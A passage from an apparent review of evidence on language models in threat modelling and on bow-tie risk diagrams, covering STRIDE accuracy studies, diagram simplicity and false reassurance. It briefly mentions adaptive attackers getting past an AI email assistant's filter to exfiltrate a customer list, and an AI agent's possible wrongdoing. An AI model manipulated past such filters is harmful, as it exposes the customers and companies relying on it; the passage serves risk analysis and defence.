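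In *Auspex* (2025), eight experts each reviewed a list of threats that an AI tool had drafted for a particular system, and they mostly agreed that the scenarios were realistic. They could also correct the STRIDE categories that the tool had assigned. One expert changed 23 per cent of the labels, and the other seven changed nothing. The tool may have been very accurate, but people also tend to accept a plausible draft. It is difficult to tell which explanation is right without a separate analysis by somebody who has not seen the draft.

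Other tests were less favourable. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models classified threats to mobile networks by STRIDE category with 72 per cent accuracy. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models and found that additional training on telecommunications or security did not consistently help. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and FRAM analyses alone. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* also reports that ChatGPT may be inadequate at STPA without human help, but suggests that with careful design it could outperform human experts.

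Many of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. For now, the best way to use a model is for the team to write its own list first and then compare it with the model's.

### Simplicity and false reassurance

Koessler and Schuett list simplicity and speed among the bow-tie's benefits, but they warn that it is prone to oversimplification and may often only make existing knowledge explicit.

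The evidence that bow-tie diagrams are simple to draw is reasonably good. Meland and colleagues' students drew usable diagrams after one lecture, and Lee and colleagues' developers completed theirs in part of an hour-long interview. However, Labunets, in a thesis on methods of assessing security risks, found that pictures can make a method feel easier to use, but that people consider it less useful once the picture becomes too large to understand. A diagram with 52 barriers, like the drilling contractor's, may have lost the simplicity that made the bow-tie attractive.

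Wolters Kluwer (2026) argues that the method's real value comes from the discussion people have while building the diagram. This is plausible, because colleagues can challenge one another's assumptions, and it is a good reason not to let a language model do all the work. But it is the opinion of a company that sells bow-tie software, and the exam experiment did not compare diagrams people made through discussion with diagrams the same people made alone.

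There is less evidence about false reassurance, since none of these experiments measured what managers believe after reading a finished bow-tie. The fault tree experiments are the closest, but they concern missing causes, not barriers that look stronger than they are. In the interviews with AI developers, one team's answer to possible wrongdoing by its agent was a disclaimer, which the developer called "a crappy solution". A bow-tie could show that disclaimer with the same kind of bar as a control that works.

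ThreatForest shows how software can make a diagram look more rigorous than the analysis behind it. The tool matched nearly every attack step to an ATT&CK technique, but raters thought only 29 per cent of the matches were defensible. It then calculated each step's chance of success partly from how closely the step's wording matched the technique. Readers would see a catalogue number and a probability beside each step, and could easily mistake both for evidence.

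Researchers could test whether bow-ties falsely reassure people by giving two groups of managers the same facts about the email assistant, including that adaptive attackers usually get past its filter. One group would see the facts in a bow-tie and the other in a plain list, and each manager would estimate the chance of losing the customer list. If the bow-tie group gave lower estimates, the diagram itself would be causing some of the overconfidence.

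A company can show each barrier's past performance beside it on the diagram. *Enhancing Bowtie Hazard Analysis* (Ricketts, 2026) describes a way to extract this information automatically from written incident reports in industries such as aerospace, by finding each mention of a barrier and whether it worked. Security teams could do the same with their own reports, but these include only the attacks that somebody noticed. If a filter missed an attack and nobody detected it, the reports would not show the failure, so the team would still need to test the filter.
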